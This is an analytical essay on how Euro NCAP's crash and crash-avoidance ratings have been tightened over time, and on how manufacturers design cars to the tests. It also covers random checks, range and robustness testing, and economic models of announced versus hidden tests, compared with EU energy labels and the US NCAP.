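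This calculation is a reasonable way to describe a fall in deaths, but it does not identify the cause. It counts a life as saved whether the reason was a stronger car, a new speed camera or a driver who stayed sober. It can also undercount the lives saved if traffic grew, because deaths might then have risen without safer cars.

By November 2025, van Ratingen was estimating 135,000 lives saved. If Euro NCAP still measures from a fixed starting level, the total will keep growing even if cars stop improving, because every year with fewer deaths than the first adds to it. The increase from 76,000 to 135,000 is therefore not evidence that the later revisions worked.

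Thatcham's estimate for the United Kingdom has similar problems. WardsAuto's *Euro NCAP Testing Saving Lives, Backers Say* (2017) reports that the number of car occupants killed or seriously injured fell from 23,000 in 1997 to 8,500 in 2015. Thatcham put the total reduction at 182,000, or 15,000 a year, but 182,000 over 18 years is about 10,000 a year. The 15,000 is roughly the difference between the 1997 and 2015 figures.

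WardsAuto also reports that deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians and cyclists fell from 14,500 to 8,500 over the same period. If casualties among car occupants had fallen at that rate, there would have been about 13,500 in 2015. The actual number was 5,000 lower, a difference equal to about a third of the total reduction among car occupants. This third is only a rough guide to what better protection inside the car may have contributed, because cars also became less dangerous to pedestrians and people may have walked or cycled more or less than before.

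### Other reasons for the fall in deaths

In Europe, the result of the same comparison depends on the years chosen. Between 2001 and 2012, deaths fell by 55% among car occupants and 41% among other road users, according to ETSC. Between 2007 and 2016, a period that includes the first seven years of the roadmaps, the falls were almost the same, at 42% for car occupants and 41% for all road users, according to the European Commission (2021).

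The figures do not show that deaths inside cars fell faster once Euro NCAP began to publish its plans. This does not mean that the roadmaps failed, because many cars on the road in 2016 were older than the first roadmap, and Euro NCAP had meanwhile turned more of its attention to pedestrians.

Legal crash standards are the main rival explanation for the earlier gains. Ward credits the European standards of 1998 with halving deaths among vehicle occupants, and attributes the 78,000 lives saved to the standards and the ratings together. The European Commission likewise says that Euro NCAP influenced car design "together with key legislative provisions". The standards took effect less than two years after the first ratings, so accident statistics alone can hardly separate the effects of the two.

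ETSC also names enforcement, driver behaviour and better roads as causes of the long decline in road deaths. These factors can also push deaths up. Road deaths in the European Union rose by 1% in 2015, to 26,300, even though newer cars kept replacing older ones. ETSC blamed a lack of political will, including less police enforcement and too little investment in safer roads. Van Ratingen reports that deaths have fallen by about 45% since 2008 but that the decline has been slowing.

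The comparisons between cars avoid most of these problems, because a police campaign or a new road affects both cars in a crash. But Lie and Tingvall pointed out that manufacturers with high safety standards tend to do well in the tests, so their cars could be safer on the road for reasons unrelated to the rating. A car designed only to score well would not necessarily share that advantage.

Volvo, which built the first four-star car, had been using real accidents to improve its cars for more than 25 years when Euro NCAP published its first results. Jakobsson and Broberg's *Designing for Equal Occupant Protection* describes the company's database of crashes in Sweden, which goes back to 1970. A high rating for a Volvo may therefore reflect safety work it would have done anyway. The rating probably made more difference to manufacturers without such a programme.

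### The effect of announcing changes early

Most of the evidence that ratings track safety predates the first roadmap, published in December 2009. Lie and Tingvall studied crashes up to 2000, and Pastor's sample ended no later than 2004, so Euro NCAP's stars were already a fair guide to serious injuries before it published a long-term plan. Kullgren and colleagues included cars launched up to 2018, but they did not set out to measure how manufacturers responded to an announcement.

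The pedestrian thresholds provide perhaps the best evidence that the tightening made cars safer. Scores improved markedly as the thresholds rose on the announced schedule, and Strandroth and colleagues found that cars with better scores caused less lasting harm to pedestrians, at least in the lower part of the range. Each step is plausible, but no study follows the same cars from the announcement to the accident records. The 2009 European regulation on pedestrian protection would also have made manufacturers improve the fronts of their cars anyway.

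The postponed reward for communication between vehicles shows that an announcement is not always enough. Early notice seems most likely to help where manufacturers already know how to build the equipment and mainly need a reason to pay for it.

To measure the effect of early notice, researchers would need to know when each model gained each piece of equipment, both in Europe and in markets where buyers ignore Euro NCAP. If manufacturers added a system to their European cars between the announcement and the start of the test, but left it off the same models elsewhere, the announcement would be a likely cause. The comparison would have to exclude equipment that European law was about to require. It would also need to include a similar change that Euro NCAP introduced at short notice, to separate the effect of the extra years to prepare from the effect of the reward itself.

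## Designing cars to the test, and testing across a range

A manufacturer that knows years ahead what Euro NCAP will test can respond in several ways. If the test concerns far-side protection, for example, it can fit a centre airbag, which should also help in many side crashes outside the protocol. Euro NCAP wants this response, even if the manufacturer only did it for the points.

A manufacturer can also design to the test, tuning a system so closely to the protocol that it works best in the exact test conditions. A car with automatic braking might stop reliably for a dummy pedestrian on an empty track, but not for the same dummy with traffic cones beside the road. This breaks no rule, because customers get the same car that was tested. It can also happen unintentionally, because engineers who repeat the official tests throughout development will mostly find and fix the faults that those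 tests reveal.

If a manufacturer cheats, the result no longer describes the car on sale. The manufacturer could, for example, fit the test car with a prototype airbag that customers will never get, or move a dummy before the crash.

### Euro NCAP's warnings

The 2009 roadmap warned mainly that "over-optimization" to Euro NCAP's ratings could draw attention away from other ways of making roads safer, such as better infrastructure and driver behaviour, and that manufacturers might not develop a safety feature further if it could not earn them another star. Designs that did well in the tests might also have drawbacks that Euro NCAP did not measure, such as being harder to repair. None of this meant that the tested systems failed in other conditions.

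Euro NCAP came closer to that problem when it discussed electronic stability control in the same roadmap. The law was about to require the system in all new models, but with only one test, for oversteer. Euro NCAP considered adding tests in other situations, such as braking in a bend or on a surface with uneven grip, to encourage more robust systems.

By 2022 Euro NCAP was more direct, writing in *Vision 2030* that its track tests still took place under "very idealised conditions" and that adding more scenarios would not guarantee that the technology worked in all circumstances on the road.

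Van Ratingen went further at a press event in Brussels. Smy, in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, quotes him as saying that for 30 years the programme had focused mainly on single-point tests, each at a known speed and configuration. He said that engineers who are paid to deliver five stars will optimise the car for five stars, and called this "the downside of Euro NCAP". Van Ratingen was describing designing to the test and did not accuse anyone of cheating, although the headline uses the word "gaming".

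### Evidence from changed test conditions

The most direct evidence comes from Euro NCAP's research. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes experiments that changed small details of standard braking tests. In one test, an adult dummy runs into the road from the far side. The researchers repeated it with a parked car on the near side, with cones or a speed bump on the road, with the dummy in dark clothes or a high-visibility jacket, and with two pedestrians instead of one. In another test, where the car approaches a stationary car, they turned the stationary car to various angles. Their overview covers four cars and records how often each change made the result worse.

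Most systems coped with moderate changes in speed and point of impact. They did worse when they had less time to react, for instance when a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting point tended to reduce performance more than changes to the scene. But a parked car or a few traffic cones made some cars brake much worse, even though those cars scored highly in the standard test. Lane-keeping systems were generally stable, except when the researchers changed where an oncoming or overtaking car would be hit.

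Some of these changes make the task harder for any system. If an obstacle hides a pedestrian, the car has less time to brake, so a worse result is not a sign that the manufacturer tuned the car to the test. The results with cones and parked cars are more suspicious, because these objects need not hide anyone or shorten the time to brake. But a system might confuse a cone with something else for reasons unrelated to the protocol.

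The evidence is limited. The overview does not report impact speeds, and the organisation that ran the experiments was also arguing for new tests. The results show that some cars with high scores were unreliable in slightly different conditions, but not how common this was among five-star cars, how much more dangerous it made them, or how much of it came from designing to the test.

A clearer example comes from crash protection, where manufacturers have designed around a quirk of the dummy. In *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, Ellway, Sandner and colleagues describe a problem with WorldSID, the dummy used in side impact tests. If its arm presses on the first chest rib, the rib bends much further than if the arm lies just above it. A small change in arm position can raise the reading from about 20 mm to 40 mm, which raises the estimated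 risk of chest injury from 0% to 50%.

Manufacturers responded with measures that lift the dummy's arm clear of the rib, and the problem has influenced how they design side airbags. They wanted to make the result less variable, which is understandable when a few millimetres can lose them so many points. But the dummy's ribs are wider than a person's at that level, so lifting its arm may improve the reading without protecting anyone better. Ellway and colleagues do not report whether these designs protect people less well than the alternatives.

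Euro NCAP now allows a different assessment of this rib under strict conditions, so that manufacturers can concentrate on people instead of the dummy. A manufacturer has to report the problem before the test and show that only the arm is loading the rib. It must also provide simulations with a human body model showing that changes in arm position do not increase the load on the chest.

### Making sure the tested car is the one on sale

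To guard against cheating, Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2015) required test cars to come from series production, have full type approval and be legal to sell to the public without modification. Euro NCAP preferred to take every car from the production line, but it also accepted cars from the first small production runs because manufacturers often want a rating ready for the launch.

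If inspectors found a part labelled "prototype" or "sample", even one unrelated to safety, several things could follow:

- For its next two models, the manufacturer lost the right to have cars selected from a list of vehicle identification numbers that it had supplied. Euro NCAP would choose them in another way, such as from a dealer's stock, and not until about a month after the first customers had received theirs.
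- Euro NCAP could audit the factory.
- The manufacturer might have to pay for an audit test, which repeated at least one of the main crashes with a car known to come from normal production. Euro NCAP withheld the rating until it had the result.

The original result stood if each relevant score in the audit test was at least 85% of the original score and the car's structure and safety equipment behaved the same way. A body region that first scored 4.0 points needed at least 3.4 in the audit. This margin allowed for normal variation between crashes, but it also meant an audit could miss a small advantage from a special part.

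The rules also left some choices to chance. If a car was available with the steering wheel on either side, Euro NCAP usually picked the side at random. For the whiplash test, it picked randomly between the driver's and front passenger's seats if they did not differ significantly. If they did, it tested the seat that seemed likely to protect less well.

Manufacturers' representatives can attend the preparation of a test, but they must ask laboratory staff to make any changes. According to Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a representative who interferes with the set-up gets a warning the first time and must leave the site the second time. Euro NCAP may also bar that person from future tests.

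The 2015 rules on retesting were more generous. If a car did unexpectedly badly, the manufacturer could change it and have it tested again at its own expense. The manufacturer then had to include the improvement in every car it built from then on and update any already in use. If no member of the public would receive a car in its original condition, Euro NCAP did not publish the problem. This gave manufacturers a reason to fix faults quickly, but the published results leave out some failed first attempts.

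None of these rules prevents manufacturers from designing cars to the test. A car bought anonymously from a dealer can be identical to every other car of its model and still perform best at the speeds in the protocol.

### Grids of predictions and spot checks

If the laboratory always aimed the dummy head at the same few places in Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests, a manufacturer could soften those and leave hard spots in between. Testing more points makes this harder, but each test costs money. To reduce the cost, Euro NCAP divides the front of the car into a grid and, since 2013, has asked the manufacturer to predict the result at each point. The laboratory then tests some of the points to check the predictions.

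Crash avoidance tests work in a similar way. Each scenario has a table that combines the car's speed with another variable, such as the point of impact. The manufacturer predicts a colour for each cell, from green for the best result to red for the worst. In the main part of the table, a green cell counts as 1, yellow as 0.75, orange as 0.5, brown as 0.25 and red as 0. If the manufacturer predicts 12 green, four yellow, two orange and two red cells out of 20, they add up to 16, and the car gets 80% of the points for that part.

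The laboratory then checks a random selection of cells, excluding those the manufacturer marked red. Euro NCAP specifies three to five checks per scenario in the main part of the table and two in the more difficult part. It allows a difference of 2 km/h in the impact speed because results vary between laboratories. If a car's result doesn't match the prediction, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.

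This method is fairer than scoring cars only on a few random tests, where one car might lose a star because it drew harder conditions than another. Every car is scored on the whole table, and the random tests only check whether the manufacturer told the truth. The drawback is that most of the score depends on the manufacturer's own figures.

Random checks of those figures are good at finding widespread exaggeration but will often miss a single wrong prediction. Suppose a table has 30 cells and the manufacturer has exaggerated six of them. Three random checks have about a 50% chance of hitting at least one of the six. If the manufacturer does the same in four scenarios, and each gets three checks, the chance of hitting at least one exaggerated cell rises to about 94%. If it exaggerates only one cell in one scenario, the chance is just 10%.

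They are also still expensive. The protocol's frontal collision scenarios add up to about 140 checks per car, before any repeats.

In 2026 Euro NCAP extended voluntary predictions to full-scale crash tests. The manufacturer can predict a dummy reading or its colour band. The prediction counts if it differs from the measured value by no more than 25% of the band's width. For example, if a band covered 8 mm of chest compression, the prediction could be off by up to 2 mm. Ellway and colleagues explain that this tolerance avoids disputes about the normal scatter between tests. But it also lets a manufacturer keep a prediction that is slightly better than the measured result.

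### Range tests for crash avoidance

In a range test, the tester picks a point from a published range of conditions. Euro NCAP introduced this approach on a large scale in 2026, after three years of work with laboratories and manufacturers. For example, one scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases, made from one combination of speeds, one point of impact, two following distances and two rates of braking. It now has eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact.

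Palao and colleagues explain that about 80% of the points for frontal and lane departure collisions come from the standard range, which covers the basic requirements. Another 10% come from an extended range, with higher speeds or impacts nearer the edge of the car. The last 10% are for robustness, meaning the car still performs well when the laboratory changes other details.

For these robustness points, the laboratory can change the target's speed, braking, starting position or direction, or have a person instead of a robot drive the car. It might speed up a cyclist by 5 km/h or turn a pedestrian by 20 degrees. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes a pedestrian who crosses at 8 km/h, 3 km/h faster than in the standard test. A human driver takes over the steering four seconds before the expected impact, and may look at a phone or the car's screen to avoid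 reacting to the target.

For each scenario, the laboratory randomly picks one of these changes for which the manufacturer has predicted a result and applies it during the checks. The car generally has to do at least as well with the change as the manufacturer predicted it would do without it. If it fails, it loses credit for that change in the scenario, and the laboratory continues the checks without the change. If it fails with the same change in two scenarios involving, say, cyclists, it loses credit for that change in every cyclist scenario. A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it has at least half the points in the standard range.

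Luck affects results more here than in the tables of predictions. A car that copes with a faster cyclist but not with one approaching at a different angle may pass or fail depending on which variation is drawn. Euro NCAP limits this effect by keeping the changes small and specifying them exactly, which it also needs to do to make results comparable between laboratories.

Other robustness points depend on what the car's sensors can recognise. They cover different types of vehicle and clothing, rain, fog, darkness, glare, roadside objects and partly hidden targets. For these, Euro NCAP relies mostly on manufacturers' own data from real driving, because it cannot easily repeat the same fog or low sun for every car. It accepts some loss of performance as long as the system keeps working. It can ask for a track test in some cases, such as headlamp glare or roadside objects, but does not do so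 routinely.

This is a serious gap, because roadside clutter was one of the changes that badly affected some cars in Euro NCAP's research. A laboratory can place cones beside a track far more easily than it can produce fog. Until laboratories routinely test with clutter, buyers have to trust manufacturers to address a weakness that Euro NCAP already knows about.

The robustness points are also too few to decide the rating on their own. They make up about six of the 60 points for frontal collisions and two of the 20 for lane departures. A car with none of them could still score about 92% for crash avoidance, well above the 80% that five stars will require from 2028. The wider standard range should influence manufacturers more for now, because most of the points depend on it.

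For low-speed collisions, Euro NCAP has widened the ranges but postponed the additional changes until 2029. By then it also wants to rely even less on isolated test points. Manufacturers would declare the speeds, angles and points of impact that their systems can handle, and Euro NCAP would assess many combinations. Van Ratingen said the aim was to be able to test anything between one speed and another. The 2026 tables are only a step towards this, because manufacturers know every cell in advance.

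A tester can sometimes avoid testing many combinations by using the hardest case. For pop-up bonnets that react to contact, Euro NCAP uses an impactor that represents the pedestrian who is hardest to detect, so a car that passes should also detect other pedestrians. This approach is more difficult with cameras and radar. The child dummy in the braking tests represents a typical child and was never meant to be the hardest one to see. Ellway and colleagues therefore do not accept good results in the pedestrian braking tests as proof that a bonnet triggered by cameras or radar would work on the road.

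### More body sizes through simulation

Crash protection also has a single-point problem. European law requires frontal protection mainly for an average-sized man, so manufacturers design belts and airbags primarily for him. A belt that holds him well in a severe crash may press too hard on an older person's chest in a milder one.

In 2026, Euro NCAP replaced its 50 km/h test against a rigid wall, which is now a legal requirement, with a new full-scale test at 35 km/h. The new test has a dummy representing a small woman in the driver's seat, one representing an average-sized man beside it, and another representing a small woman in the back. Ellway and colleagues say the milder crash was added because a significant share of injuries happen at relatively low severity and because older occupants have about twice the injury risk of younger ones. The limits for chest compression now take age into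 account.

Crashing a car for every combination of body size and speed would cost too much, so Euro NCAP uses simulations for some of them. The manufacturer first runs two tests with dummies on a sled, which reproduces the forces of a crash without destroying a car. One test, at 50 km/h, uses an average-sized male driver and a large male passenger. The other, at 56 km/h, uses a large male driver and a small female passenger. The manufacturer then simulates the same crashes, and if the results match the sled tests closely enough, its simulations of other combinations can also earn points.

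Euro NCAP has added a random check for far-side crashes. The manufacturer submits a set of simulations, and Euro NCAP picks which to repeat as physical tests. The score comes from the simulations, as with the crash avoidance tables, so that the choice of physical tests does not favour one car over another. Sled tests and simulations together account for 20 of the 100 crash protection points.

A simulation that matches one crash may still be inaccurate for another, and the risk grows the more the two crashes differ. A simulated dummy can also have the same faults as the real one. In far-side crashes, WorldSID's ribs proved too sensitive to the direction of the load when the dummy leaned into the next seat. Euro NCAP now awards points in far-side tests only for how far the head moves, and uses the other readings to cap the score. *Vision 2030* acknowledges that virtual tests require trust in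 the manufacturer and that Euro NCAP must carefully weigh how to use them in the rating.

Simulated human bodies could eventually avoid some of the dummies' faults. In 2026 manufacturers must submit such simulations to be eligible for full robustness points in frontal crashes, but the results do not yet count toward the score. Euro NCAP plans to score the results from 2029, including those from a model of an average-sized woman, for whom no suitable frontal crash dummy exists. For side impacts in 2029, it is also considering choosing at random which side of the car is hit and varying the point of impact and seat position.

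### Driving on public roads

ETSC welcomed the road checks of speed-limit information that began in 2026, because speed assistance depends on reliable information. A manufacturer cannot tune a car to a few signs on a track if the test takes place on ordinary roads in several countries. The first results suggest that road testing matters. According to The EV Report's *Three Chinese EVs Earn Five-Star Euro NCAP Ratings*, one of the cars recognised speed limits on the road with only 68% accuracy.

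Euro NCAP plans to extend road tests to other driver assistance systems from 2029. Smy reports that test drivers will cover long distances in many different situations. This should reveal faults that nobody thought to test for in a protocol, such as repeated braking for no reason.

Such faults could matter more as braking tests get harder. A manufacturer could pass more tests by making a car brake at the slightest hint of danger, which would be unpleasant and possibly dangerous in traffic. The 2026 protocol already deals with part of this risk. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in certain tests, the manufacturer must provide evidence that the system rarely brakes by mistake, and Euro NCAP can check this on the track.

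Road tests are harder to repeat than track tests. Two cars driven on different days will meet different traffic, weather and roadworks, so a small difference between their scores may not reflect a difference between the cars. Long drives also take time, and drivers cannot safely stage a collision on a public road. Euro NCAP will still need the track to find out whether a car brakes for a child who runs out from behind a van.

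### Harder tests or a different kind of test

Automatic braking shows the benefits and limits of scheduled tightening. As Euro NCAP added scenarios from 2014 onwards, manufacturers fitted the systems and made them more capable. But in research for the 2026 revision, some cars did well in a standard test and much worse after a small change to it. Most new scenarios had added specific conditions for manufacturers to design for, without testing the conditions in between.

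The side impact tests followed a similar pattern. In 2009 Euro NCAP noted that a significant percentage of cars were getting almost full points, although many people were still dying in side collisions. Ellway and colleagues report that scores are again very high despite the harder tests of 2015 and 2020, while side impacts account for 28% to 38% of serious injuries and deaths. This shows that manufacturers can catch up with a harder fixed test within a few years. It does not prove that they designed to the test, because many of the people killed or seriously injured were in older cars or in worse crashes than the tests represent.

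Scheduled tightening was therefore enough to get new equipment into cars, but it did not stop manufacturers from designing to the test. Preventing this required tests in which the manufacturer does not know exactly which conditions the laboratory will check. Manufacturers can still design for the whole published range, but this is much less of a problem, because the more conditions the range covers, the more likely the cheapest way to do well is to build a system that works in general.

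The published schedule still helped, because it gave Euro NCAP time to develop repeatable tests and manufacturers time to prepare for them. It also let Euro NCAP start with a few robustness points in 2026 and postpone the harder parts to 2029.

It is too early to say whether the new tests have made cars more reliable. To find out, Euro NCAP could compare cars designed before and after the tests changed, using conditions that are not in any protocol, such as an unfamiliar arrangement of roadside objects. If the newer cars lose less of their performance there, manufacturers have built better systems. Manufacturers are still designing to the test if the newer cars improve only within the published ranges, even though those ranges are now wider.

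## Announced tests, hidden tests and revision triggers

Euro NCAP's range tests raise the wider question of how much a tester should reveal in advance. Economists have studied the same choice in school exams, policing and pay. The answer depends largely on how much a pass is worth compared with what it takes to prepare for it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are ten crash configurations that differ in angle and point of impact, and a laboratory can afford to test only one. A manufacturer gains 10 if its car passes and pays 2 to make the car safe in one configuration.

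If the laboratory announces which of the ten configurations it will test, the manufacturer fixes only that one. If the laboratory draws one at random from all ten, each fix has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so it is worth 1, which is less than it costs, and the manufacturer fixes none. If the laboratory announces a set of four and draws one from those, each fix is worth 2.5, and the manufacturer fixes all four at a total cost of 8.

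In general, the manufacturer fixes the whole set if the number of configurations is smaller than the reward divided by the cost of a fix. Here that ratio is five, so the manufacturer fixes a set of four but would only break even on a set of five. The table shows how many configurations the manufacturer fixes at other costs and rewards.

| Reward for passing | Cost of each fix | One configuration announced | Draw from an announced set of four | Draw from all ten |
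|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Drawing from all ten configurations works best when fixes are cheap or the reward is large. When fixes are expensive, the laboratory has to announce a single configuration to get any fixes. Running more tests would not help if the total reward stayed the same, because a manufacturer will not spend more than 10 to gain 10.

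Costs also differ between manufacturers. Suppose three manufacturers pay 0.8, 2 and 4 per fix, and the reward is 10. A draw from all ten configurations produces ten fixes, all in the first manufacturer's cars. An announced set of four produces eight, split evenly between the first two. A single announced configuration produces three, one from each manufacturer. The widest draw gives the highest total in this case, but the other two manufacturers' cars get no fixes. Dacia and Citroën already consider five stars too expensive for cheap cars, and a rating with too much uncertainty could give such brands even less reason to try.

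So far each fix has been separate, but better software might make a car safe in all ten configurations at once. Suppose this costs 6. If the laboratory announces one configuration, the manufacturer still buys the single fix for 2. If it announces four, separate fixes would cost 8, so the manufacturer buys the general improvement, which also makes the car safe in the other six. A range test can therefore omit some dangers, provided it is wide enough to make a general improvement cheaper than separate fixes. Such an improvement is more realistic for automatic braking than for body structures, where strengthening one part of the car may do little for another.

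A tester can also change which configurations it tests at each revision. If manufacturers keep their earlier fixes, testing four configurations, then another four, then the last two would cover all ten in three revisions. But if a fix makes every car more expensive to build, a manufacturer has a reason to remove it once the tester stops testing for it. Euro NCAP runs this risk when it drops old tests to make room for new ones.

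### Speeding drivers and struggling pupils

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) applied similar reasoning to school exams. Critics of high-stakes exams fear that pupils will learn only what is on the test, while defenders reply that this is better than learning nothing. Lazear compared this to deterring drivers from speeding. If a few police officers could be on any road, drivers may think a fine is so unlikely that they speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers at least slow down there.

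Lazear concluded that the best rules depend on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. Incentives have to be concentrated for people who find it hard to respond, so a school should tell pupils who struggle to learn exactly what the exam requires. A vaguer standard works better for more able pupils. In the example above, the manufacturer that pays 4 for each fix is like the struggling pupil.

In research on policing, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed the same idea: police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance. A crackdown concentrates the risk of being caught, much as the announced set of four concentrates the reward for a fix.

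Lazear's argument assumes that the examiner can test only a limited number of topics and that the people taking the test have no private information. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) contrasts these assumptions with its own. The limit on topics suits crash tests, which destroy expensive cars, but the assumption about information suits them less well, because a manufacturer knows its own costs better than Euro NCAP does.

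### Hiding how much each result counts

Ederer and colleagues studied a tester who can measure everything but may hide how much each result will count. They trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. They also describe how people exploit published formulas. For example, some American law schools cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test scores used in a magazine ranking.

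In the model, an employer pays a worker for two tasks and wants effort on both. The worker finds one task easier, and only the worker knows which. If it is task 1, the cost of the worker's effort is ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where e₁ and e₂ are the efforts on the two tasks and λ ≥ 1 measures how much harder task 2 is. The employer's benefit is (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort) / (δ + 1), so balance matters more when δ is higher.

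With λ = 2 and δ = 3, a worker who puts four units of effort into the easy task and none into the other produces a benefit of 1. The worker would find it no harder to put 1⅓ units into each task, which would produce a benefit of 1⅓. But if the employer pays the same rate for both tasks, the worker does only the easy one.

The employer could correct this by paying more for the harder task, but does not know which task that is. Offering a choice of pay formulas does not solve the problem, because workers can pick the one that pays best for the task they already prefer. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to results, no set of published formulas gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

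An employer can get a worker who dislikes risk to do some of both tasks by announcing two pay formulas, each of which pays more for a different task, and drawing one at random after the worker has chosen how to work. The worker does both to avoid being paid mainly for a task they neglected. But the worker still bears more risk and needs higher pay to accept it.

The published formula is therefore better if any of these is true:

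- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker is not averse enough to risk to work on both tasks.
- The employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for the easy task.

If balance matters enough, the random draw works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task. It also does well when the worker strongly dislikes risk and luck has little influence on the measured results. In extreme versions of these cases, the employer does almost as well as if the worker had no private information.

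Euro NCAP also balances the main parts of the rating by letting a car's weakest area limit its stars, so a manufacturer cannot concentrate on whichever area is cheapest. This is consistent with the model, because Ederer and colleagues allow only simple formulas that pay in proportion to results. They concede that a sufficiently complex published formula could beat the random draw, though they consider such formulas hard to describe and understand. Star thresholds are simple enough to publish and still achieve much of the same purpose. But they cannot make manufacturers care about conditions that no laboratory will test, and hiding the exact test is most useful for those conditions.

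### Subject, level and item

A tester can decide separately whether and when to announce the subject of a test, the level a product must reach and the exact item it will face. The table shows when Euro NCAP reveals each.

| | Meaning | When manufacturers learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The kind of accident or injury, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road | In the roadmap, about two to four years ahead for most items in Roadmap 2025 |
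| Required level | The points available and the thresholds for each star | About eighteen months ahead for 2020 and two years ahead for 2026, with some later changes |
| Exact item | The speed, angle, target and other conditions of one test run | In the protocol for a fixed test; only at the time of testing for a random check |

Euro NCAP needs to announce the subject of a test first because it can affect which sensors a manufacturer buys or how it designs the car's body. If Euro NCAP kept the subject secret, a manufacturer that wanted to do well might not have time to respond.

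Manufacturers also need to know the required level to judge whether an improvement is worth its cost. If the level were hidden, some might build in a larger margin, but the tester could change the level after seeing the results. Euro NCAP's power to withhold stars from a car with unacceptable warnings has the same weakness.

The tester can keep the exact item hidden if it publishes the range from which the item will come. In the worked example, the manufacturer knows the four possible items but not which one will be drawn. This protection fails if a product can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017), which governs energy labels for household appliances and other products, states that suppliers should not be allowed to include software or hardware that automatically alters performance in test conditions.

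Hiding a test item is different from failing to publish the test method, as a US dispute shows. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the country's car safety rating programme. Its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added tests of how well cars protect pedestrians in a crash, using most of Euro NCAP's methods. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, complained in April 2025 that the agency had still not published the test procedures. Without them, manufacturers could not fully evaluate their cars or identify what they needed to change.

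NHTSA accepted that manufacturers might not want to redesign cars or pay for tests without knowing the procedure and requirements. The agency had announced the subject without enough detail for them to prepare. A published method with a random draw would have let them test their cars across the whole range.

### The European energy label

Euro NCAP plans its revisions by date. The alternative is a revision trigger, a measured condition that obliges the tester to revise a test. The European Union uses one for its energy labels, which grade products from A to G.

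As products improved, the scales on the older labels gained the classes A+, A++ and A+++. For most air conditioners, the rules scheduled another plus every two years until the scale reached A+++. By 2017, some labels were saturated, with all or most products in the top classes. The scales also differed between product groups, so a buyer could think a better class existed when it did not.

The European Union used fixed dates to return to a plain A to G scale. The European Commission had to adopt new labels for the first products by November 2018 and for most others by August 2023. It had until August 2030 for heating products, because their technology was changing slowly.

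Further changes depend on what people buy. The Commission has to review a new label if it estimates that either of these conditions holds and expects the technology to develop further:

- 30% of the units sold in the European Union are in class A.
- 50% of the units sold are in classes A and B together.

The Commission then has 36 months to complete a study and present it to a forum that includes governments, industry and consumer groups. It must add draft rules only "where appropriate", so the trigger obliges it to review the label but not to change it. If neither condition holds within eight years, the Commission must find out whether something has prevented the label from working as intended.

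When the Commission introduces a new scale, it must set class A so that it expects no product to qualify at first and a majority of models to take at least ten years to get there. If it expects faster progress, it must leave class B empty too. The aim is to encourage better products without burdening suppliers and shops with frequent new labels.

The trigger is too new to have much of a track record. The Commission was supposed to design the new labels to last at least ten years, and even if it had met its first deadline, the earliest ones would have been in shops for less than seven years by October 2026. The older labels show that the scale needed some rule of this kind, but they don't show that this one will work.

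The time allowed for the review may be too long. Suppose class A's share of sales grows by ten percentage points a year. Even if the Commission notices as soon as the share reaches 30%, it will be 60% by the time the study is due, and the new label will still be some time away. A trigger for a fast-changing product would need a lower percentage or a shorter review.

Euro NCAP's rating would have met the 30% condition easily, since most of the cars sold with a valid rating have five stars. But Euro NCAP could not simply copy the rest of the rule, because the energy label is compulsory, whereas a manufacturer can avoid a poor grade in a voluntary rating by not taking part. Euro NCAP came close to emptying its top class with its 2012 thresholds, but it gave manufacturers three years to reach them.

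Energy labels are also easier to tighten because they grade efficiency, and the Commission can move the boundaries between classes. Euro NCAP could use the share of five-star cars to decide when to raise its thresholds, but not to decide whether to start testing for motorcycles or forgotten children. It also couldn't use the share to find out whether manufacturers were designing to the test, because the share rises whether cars improve in general or only in the tested conditions.

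The main advantage of a fixed date is that manufacturers can plan around it. They can see a trigger approaching, but it is harder to plan for because its timing depends on what their competitors sell. For the tester, a fixed date can come too late if progress is fast, or lead to an unnecessary review if little has changed. A sensible compromise would be to set a latest date for each review and let a trigger bring it forward.

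### The American programme

The American programme is much older than Euro NCAP, but it has made major changes far less often. After starting with frontal crashes, NHTSA added a side impact test in 1996, rollover assessments in 2000 and 2003, and a side pole test in 2011. The last major upgrade was for model year 2011, with smaller additions since, including automatic braking from model year 2018.

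The agency gives stars for crash and rollover results, and a checkmark for each driver assistance system that meets its requirements. When it introduced the checkmark for forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles qualified, and by 2023 the share had risen to 92%. For one form of automatic braking, the share rose from less than 5% in 2017 to more than 80% for model year 2023.

NHTSA presents these figures as evidence that checkmarks encourage manufacturers to improve their cars. The checkmarks may have helped, although falling sensor prices would have had a similar effect. But buyers now learn little from a checkmark that 92% of vehicles earn. If the share for collision warning grew steadily, it passed 30% in about 2014, ten years before the agency decided on its next large update.

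NHTSA's star ratings may have a similar problem. In *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*, the National Consumers League, an American consumer group, calls them a "participation trophy" and claims that nearly all manufacturers earn four or five stars. The claim comes from a campaign group and is not a count of results.

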